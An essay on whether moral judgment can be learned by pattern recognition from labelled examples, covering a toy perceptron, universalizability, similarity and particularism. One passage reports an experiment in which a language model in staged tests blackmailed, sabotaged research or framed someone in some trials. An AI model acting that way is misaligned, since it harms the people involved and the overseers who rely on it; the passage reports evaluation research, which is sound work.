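# Whether moral intelligence can be reproduced by pattern recognition trained on examples of right and wrong

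## What is the claim, and how would a machine learn right from wrong by example?

In machine learning, engineers supply examples and an algorithm fits a computer program to them, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. This has worked well for recognising faces and filtering junk mail, and several writers have proposed that it would work for morality too. The proposal is that a program fitted to enough cases, each labelled right or wrong, will judge new cases as a morally intelligent person would. Moral intelligence here means the ability to judge and respond well in moral matters, including in unfamiliar cases. The proposal relies on an old idea in moral philosophy, that like cases deserve like treatment. Both philosophers and computer scientists have objected to the proposal.

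In *We can train AI to identify good and evil* (2018), Ambarish Mitra presented a popular version of the claim to readers of the news site Quartz. The World Economic Forum's profile *Ambarish Mitra* lists him as chief executive and co-founder of Blippar, a company specialising in augmented reality and computer vision. He assumed that a perfect moral system exists "somewhere in our consciousness", and thought it could be found by collecting what every person thinks is right, following those opinions across generations, and analysing the results by machine. His model was Judge Hercules, the imaginary jurist of Ronald Dworkin's *Law's Empire* (1986), who understands the law so fully that he sees how a ruling in one case bears on all the others. Mitra hoped for fairer decisions on mortgages, hiring and public policy, but conceded that careless data collection could produce a morality that represents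 the worst of humanity.

The two halves of the essay are hard to reconcile. Hercules is consistent because he works from principles, but a survey of everybody's opinions will be full of contradictions, and Mitra does not explain how analysis would derive consistent principles from them.

*Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?*, a blog post from REINS, a research project at Utrecht University, is a short, blunt reply. It objects that learning systems copy, and probably magnify, the biases of whoever provides the examples, and that they are good at statistical relations but bad at causal ones. It argues that Mitra's biggest mistake was to equate morality with whatever the cases in an enormous training set have in common.

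Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues had already worked out a more careful version in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They wanted a general method for machines that must make moral choices, such as a self-driving car about to crash or software that matches kidney donors to patients. They proposed drawing on philosophy and psychology to list the features that bear on right and wrong, and asking people to judge a set of dilemmas. Each dilemma becomes a list of feature values with a human judgment attached. A standard learning algorithm then uses these examples to find a rule that sorts actions into right and wrong, including in dilemmas that nobody has judged. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of the field, describes this sorting of actions as the key approach in machine-learning work on ethics. Delphi, a neural network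 that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on everyday moral judgments in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), uses the same approach.

### The argument in four premises

Mitra and the Duke University group around Conitzer both rely on something like the following reasoning, though neither sets it out step by step. A verdict is a judgment that an act or case is right, wrong, permissible or impermissible. A feature is any property of a case that a judge or a program can take into account, such as "done in self-defence". A labelled example is a described case paired with the verdict the program should give.

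1. Relevantly similar cases, meaning cases alike in the respects that bear on the verdict, deserve the same verdict.
2. So verdicts follow a pattern in the features of cases.
3. A learning system can acquire that pattern from enough labelled examples.
4. Morality concerns action, so a system with the right verdicts on actions has what moral intelligence requires.

If all four hold, a machine could reproduce moral intelligence by pattern recognition.

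Premise 1 requires consistency, and some opponents of machine-learned ethics accept a version of it. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) hold that anyone who takes a set of reasons to justify an act must take them to justify the same act for everyone else to whom they apply. Their example is a shoplifter who steals a watch because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it, so he cannot consistently hold that his reasons justify theft for everyone who has them. Philosophers who attack premise 1 doubt that the requirement applies in every moral case, or think it has little content until someone settles which similarities matter.

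Consistency alone does not justify the "so" in premise 2. It guarantees only that cases alike in every relevant respect get the same verdict, and a million unrelated rulings could pass that test. For a pattern to be learnable, verdicts must also depend on features regularly enough that some cases are a guide to others. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith illustrate how verdicts depend on features in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. An act breaks a promise, and we think it wrong. We learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and we think it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we go back to thinking it wrong.

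Particularists accept examples of this kind but deny that they form a pattern. Particularism is the view that moral judgment does not depend on principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares the search for moral principles to the long effort to define truth, knowledge and probability. Brilliant philosophers have spent whole careers on that effort without an accepted result, and one plausible explanation is that there is no definition to find. This comparison is a stronger objection to principles that people can write down than to a statistical pattern spread over thousands of numbers. That is one reason the argument from examples appeals to people who have given up on moral rules.

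Most of the objections from computer science target Premise 3, including REINS's complaints about copied bias and missing causes. Kim and colleagues add the more basic objection that labels record what people think, and that no number of reports such as "many people find deception to be unethical" can establish a moral claim such as "lying is unethical" without a further moral premise. They also argue that hiring professional ethicists to write the labels would not solve the problem, since research has found ethicists' intuitions to be as vulnerable to bias as anyone else's.

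Conitzer and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of mistaken labels. When a program learns from many people, one person's odd mistakes average out, and the rule that best fits all the examples may disagree with some of their labels. The trained program could therefore be more reliable than any of its teachers. But a prejudice that most of the labellers share will not average out, because the algorithm learns it as part of the pattern.

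A different challenge to premise 3 comes from law and ethical argument, where people decide a new case by comparing it with old ones and arguing over which differences matter. It is doubtful that a program that only registers similarity can do this. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) concedes that his own network for classifying moral cases could not by itself offer reasons.

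Critics of premise 4 object that morality also covers motives, character, feeling and what a person notices in the first place. Researchers have mostly proceeded as if the premise were true. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the ethical competence of language models (programs, such as chatbots, that produce text). All but one of the papers test the models' verdicts on cases.

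### A small worked example

An invented program, far simpler than any in use, is enough to show how learning from labelled examples works. It deals with cases in which somebody dies, and it takes account of five features. Each feature has a weight, which is a number saying how strongly the feature counts for or against the act:

| Feature | Starting weight |
|---|---|
| kills | −3 |
| lets die | −1 |
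| for money | −2 |
| frees from an imposed burden | +2 |
| self-defence | 0 |

To judge a case, the program adds up the weights of the features that are present. A positive sum means "permissible", and zero or less means "impermissible". Killing for money scores −5, and letting someone die to be free of an imposed burden scores +1. The weights come from earlier training, and self-defence has a weight of zero because no example so far has contained it. *Perceptrons*, a set of teaching slides from UMass Amherst, describes the same method with words such as "free" and "money" as the features.

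Now the trainers add the example "kills in self-defence", labelled permissible. The program scores it −3 + 0 = −3, which gives the wrong verdict. When a verdict matches the label, the weights stay the same. When the score is too low, the algorithm adds 1 to the weight of every feature present in the case, and when the score is too high, it subtracts 1. This procedure is called the perceptron rule and dates to Rosenblatt in 1958, according to lecture slides from Wesleyan University.

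One correction moves "kills" to −2 and "self-defence" to +1, for a total of −1, which is still wrong. A second moves them to −1 and +2, and the case scores +1. Oregon State University's *Exploration 2.3*, a course page, has the general formula. Write the case as a list **x**, with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one absent, and the weights as a list **w**. The score is **w·x**, the sum of the weights that meet a 1. After a correction upwards the new score is

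(**w** + **x**)·**x** = **w·x** + **x·x**

and **x·x** is simply the number of features present. Here it is 2, so each correction lifts the score by 2, from −3 to −1 to +1. A correction always makes the program less wrong about the case in hand, but one correction may not be enough.

By the same algebra, a correction made on **x** changes the score of any other case **z**, even one that nobody labelled, by **x·z**, the number of features the two cases share. This is how the toy program generalises, or gives verdicts on cases outside its training examples.

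| Case | Before | After one correction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| kills in self-defence (labelled permissible) | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| lets an attacker die in self-defence | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| kills to be free of an imposed burden | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| kills for money | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| lets die for money | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The second row shows the result the trainers would hope for. Someone bars the door against an attacker, who then dies in the cold. No example covered this case, but the program now gives the verdict most people would give, because the case involves self-defence, like one it has learned. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania express the more general hope that a program corrected on a mistake should do better on future data.

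The third row has moved by the same amount for the same kind of reason. It shares "kills" with the corrected example, so the program now classes a man who kills the elderly relative in his care as having acted permissibly, though nobody labelled that case. The correction should have applied only to self-defence, but the algorithm could not determine which of the two features made the killing permissible, so it split the correction between them. "Kills" and "lets die" now both stand at −1, so the program no longer treats killing as worse than letting die, because of an example unrelated to that difference. The program extends verdicts to cases that are alike in any listed respect, whereas premise 1 was about cases that are alike in the relevant respects.

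More examples can repair the damage, but they can also change other verdicts. If the trainers label "kills to be free of an imposed burden" impermissible, one correction lowers its score to −1. The same correction lowers the weight on "kills" to −2 and the score of the self-defence case to 0, which makes that case wrong again. A second correction, this time on the self-defence case, gets both labelled cases right, with weights of −1 for "kills", +3 for "self-defence" and +1 for "frees from an imposed burden". But the score for letting someone die to be free of a burden has now fallen from +1 to 0, making it impermissible, and again nobody asked for that change. The slides from Wesleyan University include a guarantee that the rule will find weights that fit every label if such weights exist, but the guarantee does not cover unlabelled cases.

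The program in this example learns a boundary between two groups of cases. Taken literally, the Utrecht reply's charge that Mitra reduces morality to what all the examples have in common therefore misdescribes this kind of learning. After the two corrections, the program classified both killing in self-defence and letting die to escape a burden as permissible, although the two share no feature. The worry behind the charge remains, however, because many boundaries fit the same examples, and the examples do not determine which of them is morality.

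All of this depended on someone having chosen the five features. Conitzer and colleagues describe a case in which the list of features is too short. A runaway train will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it to another track, where it will kill one other person. If the options are described only by who chooses and who dies, they are symmetric, and no amount of training could separate them. Yet many people think it wrong to divert the train. Their remedy is to mark one option as passive, but someone who already knows that this distinction matters has to add it.

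A weighted sum is also limited in a way particularists would point out, because each feature always counts in the same direction regardless of the other features. Modern neural networks do not have this limit. They pass a case through many layers of weights, build their own features from ordinary text, and can represent a consideration that counts for an act in one setting and against it in another. They still adjust weights to reduce error on examples, and they still apply what they learn to cases that resemble the examples in ways their designers did not choose.

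### What "reproduce" can mean

Whether such a program reproduces moral intelligence depends on which of three achievements the word stands for.

The least demanding version of the claim is that a program can give the same moral verdicts as people. This is easy to measure, and 52 of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues compare a model's judgments with some reference standard, such as the answers of paid volunteers or experts. But people's moral judgments shift with the wording of a dilemma and with the order in which dilemmas appear. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a program meant to mirror human judgment would have to copy those shifts, while one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them. Past a certain point, matching people more closely could therefore make a program's judgments worse.

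Judging new cases well requires more. A case that only recombines the five features above is new in a weak sense. In real life, a good judge often has to pick out the relevant features from a mass of detail because nobody has listed them. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered. Their research group, MINT Lab at the Australian National University, has since reported in *Language Model Moral Competence* that models did better than lay people on standard short scenarios, but several did worse than people on new cases that buried the relevant features in detail.

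The most demanding sense is understanding why an act is right or wrong, beyond knowing that it is. The philosopher Joshua May, who has worked with Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter (UAB Reporter, 2026). For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it is part of a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. May and his co-authors propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details and checking that only the relevant ones change the answer. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might. The toy program would fail this standard because its final value of +3 for self-defence comes from how often the trainers had to correct it, which has nothing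 to do with why people may defend themselves.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, a machine can give matching verdicts and perhaps judge new cases well. Only premise 4 extends this to moral intelligence as a whole, by assuming that judging actions well doesn't require understanding.

One recent experiment suggests that examples of good conduct work better when they include reasons, even if conduct is all we care about. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in staged situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of trials. Further training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained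 its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

These results come from a developer testing its own model. They measure behaviour, so they cannot show whether the model understood the reasons it was trained on. The transcripts with reasons were still examples, so the experiment is evidence against teaching with bare demonstrations, but it leaves open how much a model could learn from richer examples.

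## Must similar cases always be judged alike?

A father who punishes one child for hitting and lets the other off owes them an explanation. He can say that one hit first and the other hit back, but not that the two cases were the same in every way and only one was wrong. Premise 1 builds on this ordinary demand, from which moral philosophers have drawn two theses.

Supervenience is the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If one act is wrong and another is not, they must also differ in something else, such as what the agent knew or who got hurt. Universalizability is the thesis that whoever judges an act right for one person must judge it right for anyone in relevantly the same situation. It concerns what people commit themselves to when they judge, whereas supervenience would hold even if nobody judged the cases. Moral consistency means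 keeping that commitment by giving the same verdict to cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way.

### Hare's argument and what it offers a learner

The best-known defence of universalizability comes from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. Lemasters sets out his argument in *Hare on Universalizability*. Descriptive words follow rules, so a person who calls one letter box red must call anything of exactly the same colour red, or the word means nothing when he uses it. Hare held that moral words also have descriptive meaning, because an act is good or bad because of other facts about it. So a person who calls an act wrong must have some feature of it in mind, and must also call wrong any other act that is like it in the relevant respects.

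Hare added that moral judgments are prescriptive. Anyone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" accepts the instruction "let me do this". He combined the two ideas in an example about debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. B is inclined to say that he ought to imprison A, but this judgment would commit him to the principle that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who won't pay. C is in that position towards B, so B would also have to accept "let C put me in prison". He can't sincerely accept that, so he has to give up the judgment about A. The argument applies even if B has no creditor, because the principle also covers an imagined case with the roles reversed.

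B has some ways out. He can decline to make any moral judgment about A, or admit that his "ought" was never a moral one. He can also point to a difference between the two debts, provided he would still count it as relevant if the roles were reversed. Or he can be what Hare called a fanatic, someone so committed to jailing debtors on principle that he is willing to go to prison himself.

The fanatic does not contradict himself, which shows how heavily the argument relied on B's dislike of prison. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) accepted that nothing substantially moral follows from universalizability alone. He later tried to derive more from it, arguing that people who prescribe for everyone alike must give equal weight to everyone's preferences, which is a form of utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, this argument drew almost as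 much scepticism as attention.

It is easy to see why these theses appeal to someone who wants to train a machine. Write *d* for the complete non-moral description of a case and *v* for the correct verdict on it. Supervenience then amounts to this, for any cases *a* and *b*:

if *d*(*a*) = *d*(*b*), then *v*(*a*) = *v*(*b*)

If supervenience is true, each description of a case has only one correct verdict. Verdicts are then a mathematical function of descriptions, and learning algorithms try to approximate functions. If supervenience were false, the same description could deserve "right" on one occasion and "wrong" on another, and no program could get both correct. Universalizability also lets the trainers leave out names. If it doesn't matter that the thief was Smith, a verdict on Smith is also evidence about a similar theft by Jones.

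However, the function takes complete descriptions, and a program gets only partial ones. In the runaway-train case from Conitzer and colleagues, many people saw a moral difference between two options whose descriptions matched. Real cases also never match completely. Hare could avoid this problem by imagining a perfect match with the roles reversed, but a program has to judge actual cases that are alike in some ways and different in others.

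Universalizability also does not guarantee that the function is simple. Hare distinguished universal principles, which mention no particular individual, from general ones, which cover a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is much less general than "always tell the truth", but equally universal. A morality could therefore consist of a great many very narrow principles, all of them universal.

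### Which likenesses count?

A judge can't apply the maxim "treat like cases alike" without a criterion for deciding which cases are alike. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), divided justice into a constant part, this maxim, and a varying part, the criterion for deciding when cases are alike for a given purpose. He compared justice with tallness. A tall child may be no taller than a short man, because the standard for tallness changes with the kind of thing we are measuring.

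The American law professor Peter Westen went further in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982). He argued that the maxim is circular, because it requires us to treat like people alike, and like people are those we ought to treat alike. We can escape the circle by stating a moral rule about who deserves what, but then we can simply apply that rule, and the talk of equality adds nothing.

Imagine a judge who condemns every left-handed defendant and acquits everyone else. Beside him sits a judge who condemns those who stole. Four people come before them, each accused of taking a purse:

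| Took the purse? | Left-handed? | Fair judge | Judge who condemns the left-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | condemns | condemns |
| yes | no | condemns | acquits |
| no | yes | acquits | condemns |
| no | no | acquits | acquits |

Both judges are consistent, because neither has ever given different verdicts on cases that were alike in the respect he considers relevant. The second judge can even pass Hare's test, as long as he sincerely accepts that he should go to prison if he turns out to be left-handed.

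Don Locke, a critic of Hare whose objections Lemasters reports, gives a purer example. Nimrod Q. Poindexter claims that he should rule, on the principle that persons named Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule. Locke argues that calling a name morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, so it cannot be part of an argument that was supposed to be purely logical. He concluded that universalizability amounts to the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different. Lemasters answers that Hare never meant to settle which reasons are good, and offered only a test that people can apply to their own judgments. That is a fair defence of Hare, but it fully concedes the critic's objection to premise 1.

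The cases themselves may not settle the matter for us. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" from the early 1970s, argues that no two things are simply more similar than any other two. Any two things have some property in common, so saying only that they are similar is always true and never informative. Counting shared properties doesn't help either. If we treat a property as the class of things that have it, a theft shares exactly as many properties with a gift as with another theft. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. With *n* things, every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in or out.

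Goodman argues that counting only the important properties doesn't solve the problem, because importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander might group suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination. If we specify the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous, since we have then said only that both have a certain property. Westen makes the same complaint about equality.

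Psychologists have answered part of Goodman's case. In 1977 Amos Tversky published a measure of similarity that counts the features two things share and subtracts the features that only one of them has, with weights that can vary with context. Similarity can therefore be exact, but the measure doesn't supply the weights, and in moral cases the dispute is over which weights to use.

### What consistency excludes, and what examples add

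Consistency rules out more than the emptiness objection may suggest. If a judge decides 100 cases and each could go either way, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of verdicts, a number with 31 digits. If only two yes-or-no features are relevant, as in the table, the cases fall into at most four kinds. A consistent judge has to treat all cases of the same kind alike, so he can't condemn left-handed strangers but acquit his left-handed nephew. That leaves at most 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of verdicts.

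The sixteen still include a judge who condemns the left-handed and another who condemns everybody. The exclusion of the others also depends on choosing two relevant features beforehand. With seven features there are 128 possible kinds of case, so each of the 100 cases could be the only one of its kind, and consistency would then exclude nothing. This quantifies Locke's triviality. The more differences a judge may count as relevant, the less consistency constrains him, and consistency doesn't limit which differences he may count.

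A more promising reply is that nobody has to settle the relevant features in advance, because a program can learn them from examples. The kind of program described earlier, which adds up weights and corrects them after each mistake, can do this in a small way. It takes the four defendants in order, with the fair judge's verdicts as labels. The weights for taking the purse and for left-handedness both start at zero, and a positive score means "condemn". The first defendant scores 0, which is wrong, so both weights rise to 1. The second comes out right. The third, who is left-handed but took nothing, scores 1, which is wrong, so the weight on left-handedness falls back to 0. All four verdicts are now correct. After two corrections, the program has learned that taking the purse counts and left-handedness doesn't, without anyone specifying which feature matters.

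The same procedure can be run with the other judge's verdicts. The correction after the first defendant again raises both weights to 1. The second defendant is a right-handed thief whom this judge acquits, so the next correction returns the weight on taking the purse to 0. As before, all four of the program's verdicts match the labels after two corrections, and nothing in the process indicates that one of the two programs is unjust.

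So the reply shows that a learner can discover which likenesses count, at least when the examples vary the features separately. If the learner saw only the first and last defendants, more than one rule would fit. But the moral content comes entirely from whoever wrote the labels. Premise 1 remains true despite Westen's attack, but it contributes very little, and the substance of the argument for moral machines has to come from premise 3.

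### Captain Vere's verdict

Some philosophers think premise 1 is false, at least for certain verdicts. In a 1957 article that Lemasters discusses, Alasdair MacIntyre considered Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who must choose between joining de Gaulle's forces and staying with his mother. MacIntyre argued that the student may decide he ought to go without thinking that anyone else in his place would be wrong to stay. Similarly, a pacifist can say that he ought to keep out of a war but that he cannot condemn responsible people who fight.

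Although Locke did not support Hare's thesis, he found a gap in MacIntyre's argument. The student may think someone else is wrong to stay, yet not blame him for it. A person can decline to blame others and still hold that the same verdict applies to everyone, so MacIntyre's examples do not show that the verdict varies from person to person.

Peter Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, gave an example that is harder to explain away in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965), which discusses Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Claggart, a superior who hates the innocent young sailor Billy, falsely accuses him of stirring up mutiny. Billy, unable to speak, strikes Claggart in frustration and kills him. Captain Vere has to try the case. Military law requires him to condemn Billy, while natural justice favours clemency, and Vere condemns him.

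Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and concluded that he could not have done what Vere did, yet he thought Vere had acted rightly. Vaughan (2025) explains in *Moral Particulars in Literature* that Winch weighed the same considerations as Vere and came to a different decision. He did not claim to have noticed anything Vere overlooked, or attribute the difference to culture or historical period. His claim covers only some first-person judgments of the form "this is what I ought to do", so most moral verdicts could still be universalizable. But if he is right about those judgments, a complete description *d* of Vere's circumstances does not fix a single verdict *v* for whoever has to decide.

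Vaughan also reports the objection that Vere's decision is universalizable in his own view, because he thinks that any captain in his position owes the same allegiance to the King. This is a good point about Vere, but it does not count against Winch's own judgment, since Winch can hold that Vere decided rightly and was mistaken to think that his decision bound everybody else. A critic who then insists that a verdict is correct only if it is correct for every rational agent assumes what Winch denies. Lilian Alweiss, in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), argues that neither of the examples Winch relies on proves his point, and that people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory fails to give an answer. But *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) maintains that nobody has successfully refuted Winch.

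The most useful reply to Winch is to accept his verdicts but change the description of the case. Vere and Winch have different characters, and if a person's character can affect what he ought to do, it belongs in the description, so their situations were never the same. Anyone with Vere's character in Vere's position should condemn Billy, while anyone with Winch's character in that position should not. Locke had already noticed that universalizability allows this. If I ought to see *Hamlet* because I would enjoy it, then so should anyone else who would enjoy it, but the principle does not cover people who would be bored.

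The reply succeeds as a defence of premise 1, because verdicts now differ only where the cases differ. It is more doubtful whether the reply helps a machine. We may be unable to know that Winch is a man who could not condemn Billy until he faces the question and finds that he can't, and a feature that appears only together with the verdict can't be used to predict it. MacIntyre made a related complaint, that in a complex situation phrases such as "someone like me" become vacuous. Where a person's character has already shown itself in other decisions, a program could in principle use it, but its examples would have to describe the people deciding as well as the acts. The examples that Conitzer and colleagues proposed contain features of dilemmas, and Delphi learned from short descriptions of everyday situations.

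### Adam's dilemma and the moral adviser

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, applies a related idea to artificial intelligence. He takes it from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. Sparrow makes two arguments, one about the person who has to decide and the other about the person who gives advice.

The argument about deciding starts with a story about Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything possible, Zack will probably live another ten years in reduced health. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. A friend recommends an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which can predict very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam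 follows its advice and sleeps well.

Sparrow expects us to find this shallow. We don't react that way to Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage interest, or to Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Sparrow argues that the cases differ because nobody can take over Adam's decision, whereas anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him. If the decision turns out badly, Adam will be the one who feels remorse, however good the advice was. On this view, machines cannot be ethical because no decision is theirs in that sense, and Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine whose life could be blighted by guilt.

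Unlike Winch, Sparrow expressly denies that two people facing Adam's dilemma could decide differently and be "equally right". He believes that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that people cannot make a decision correct just by approving of it. But he also says that a person's character and history can partly shape the dilemma, so two people in outwardly identical circumstances may face different ones. The reply to Winch can easily accommodate this by including the person in the description of the case. Sparrow's story therefore does little to weaken premise 1. It is more relevant to premise 4, because it suggests that Adam could receive the correct verdict and still fail to respond well.

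Gogoshin's short conference paper *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023) replies to Sparrow by changing the story. In this version, Adam has lived for a long time with an AI called Hal, which has observed him so closely that it can predict most of his choices. Adam agonises over his father without reaching a decision, and time is running out. He considers flipping a coin, but then asks himself who knows him best and takes Hal's advice, fully aware that he remains responsible. Gogoshin thinks this Adam deserves no moral criticism, and many readers will probably agree.

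If so, part of what bothered us about the original Adam was his thoughtlessness, not the use of a machine in itself. Hal also illustrates the reply to Winch, because it is a pattern-recogniser that takes the judge's character into account. But an adviser that predicts what Adam would choose, given his values, will reproduce whatever is wrong with those values. Gogoshin concedes that Hal may have no values of its own, and that the story does not establish what it is to be ethical. Gogoshin also claims that a dilemma has right and wrong answers only relative to the people involved, if at all. This departs further from premise 1 than anything Sparrow asks for.

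Sparrow bases his argument about advice on what he calls moral authority. We listen when certain people speak about grief or betrayal because their lives have given them something to say. The same sentence can be profound coming from them and banal printed on a tea towel. We rely on a speaker's history, face, voice and manner to judge whether he is wise or merely glib. Machines have no lives of the relevant kind and no expressive bodies, so Sparrow concludes that they can be neither wise nor foolish. Because the value of moral advice depends on who gives it, he also concludes that statements collected from textbooks or interviews are not enough for training, and that no body of ethical truths exists that could serve as a training set.

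In Media Evolution's 2022 essay *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, Nikolaj Møller, an ethicist at a Copenhagen consultancy, gives three counterexamples to this argument. We often judge an author's wisdom from a book alone. We might take advice from a paralysed veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice. A shy, stammering man called Henry, who has spent years living by Christian values, may have excellent judgment on Christian matters although he has no authority in his community. Møller concludes that good judgment is what matters in an adviser, however we come to recognise it.

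The examples of the book and the veteran show that a face and a tone of voice are unnecessary. They don't show that Sparrow's more important requirement, having lived a certain kind of life, is unnecessary, because the author and the veteran both meet it. Henry does too, and the relatives who trust him know it. Møller's own list of credentials for a good moral judge begins with relevant experience, which brings back Sparrow's requirement. Gogoshin has a better answer to the tea towel example. A person can read a message on a tea towel, know nothing about who wrote it, think it over and decide that it is true and worth acting on.

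That answer also exposes the weak step in Sparrow's claim about training sets. Authority affects how seriously we take a moral statement, but it doesn't make the statement true, and Sparrow himself insists that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's approval. A program could therefore learn from a collection of correct verdicts even if nobody in it spoke with authority. Sparrow's stronger point, borrowed from Gaita, is that sentimental or shallow thinking is itself a way of being wrong about a moral matter, not just a cause of wrong answers. Two people may both say that Adam should let his father die, one after honest thought and the other out of sentimentality. A training set that records only their verdicts would give both the same label.

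## Is there a pattern in right and wrong for a learner to find?

Suppose you borrow a book from a friend and then find out that she stole it from a library. Borrowing something is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but here it is no reason at all, because she has no more right to the book than you do. Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, uses cases like this to show that a feature's moral significance can reverse (Levine, *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*). Telling the truth is usually good, but it would be regrettable to willingly tell a Gestapo agent the truth, even about the time of day.

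According to Premise 2, verdicts follow a pattern in the features of cases. If the same feature can count for an act in one case and against an act in another, there might seem to be no stable pattern for a learner to learn.

### Features that change sides

According to Dancy's holism about reasons, a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. In his entry *Moral Particularism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that reasons of every kind work this way. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks it would be strange if moral reasons alone behaved differently.

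Holism holds that context can change or remove a reason, which goes beyond the familiar point that one reason can outweigh another. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, mentions someone who breaks a promise to meet for lunch to help the victim of a car accident. The promise still counts for something, but the accident counts for more. In the case of the stolen book, by contrast, the reason to return it to your friend has disappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a funny remark to illustrate several ways context can affect a reason. A receptive audience enables the humour to be a reason for making the remark, an unduly sombre mood strengthens that reason, and the joke's offensiveness may cancel it.

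Particularists use holism to argue against generalism, the view that moral judgment depends on principles. Some principles are absolute, such as "breaking a promise is always wrong". Others are contributory standards, under which a feature counts for or against an act but doesn't settle the verdict alone. The lunch case refutes the absolute principle about promises but not the corresponding contributory standard, while holism threatens both kinds of principle.

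Generalists often respond by describing the features more fully. Dancy observes that the pleasure people take in watching a hanging makes the hanging worse. Brad Hooker, in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad* (1999), suggests separating sadistic pleasure, which always counts against an act, from non-sadistic pleasure, which always counts for it. The same approach works for the book, since a duty to return things to their rightful owners is never a reason to return them to a thief. But these fuller descriptions can be hard to complete. As Garrett Cullity notes in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a symposium with Richard Holton, people also enjoy malice that falls short of sadism, and destruction that harms nobody. The only short description that excludes every bad kind seems to be "innocuous enjoyment", which already contains a moral judgment. A programmer who used that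 as a feature would be giving the program part of the answer.

Premise 2 does not depend on these repairs, because features can change sides in a regular way. Holton's example is a compost heap full of worms, which thrive only at a certain acidity. The same material can therefore be good for one heap and bad for another, yet composting is perfectly orderly. The stolen book is orderly too:

| Do you give the book back to the lender? | Did the lender steal it? | Verdict |
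|---|---|---|
| yes | no | right |
| yes | yes | wrong |
| no | no | wrong |
| no | yes | right |

A program that only adds up weights cannot learn this table. Let *a* be the weight for giving the book back, *b* the weight for the theft, and *c* a fixed number that the program adds in every case. A positive total means "right". The two right cases require *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0. The two wrong cases require *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 0 and *c* ≤ 0, which together give *a* + *b* + 2*c* ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both conditions.

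The difficulty disappears if the program also has a combined feature, "gives stolen goods back to the thief". With weights of +1, +1 and −3 for the three features, and *c* at zero, the four rows score 1, −1, 0 and 1, so all four are classified correctly. Neural networks can build such features themselves, so holism rules out the simplest kind of moral learner, but there is still a pattern to find.

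Generalists have made the same point about principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant arguably thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in an act's favour only when the happiness is consistent with the moral law. This principle allows the same feature to count in favour of some acts but not others. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happen to hold are "cosmic accidents". Even if he is right, a learner could still use those principles.

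A particularist could make the stronger claim that no finite formula leads from all the reasons in a case to the verdict. This would be a problem for a learner, since every trained program is a finite formula. Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists are committed to this claim, and that it undermines their own notion of a reason. To call something a reason is to say that it counts in favour of an act, and Berker thinks "counts in favour of" becomes an empty metaphor if we give up any account of how reasons combine into a verdict.

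### Do right acts have anything in common?

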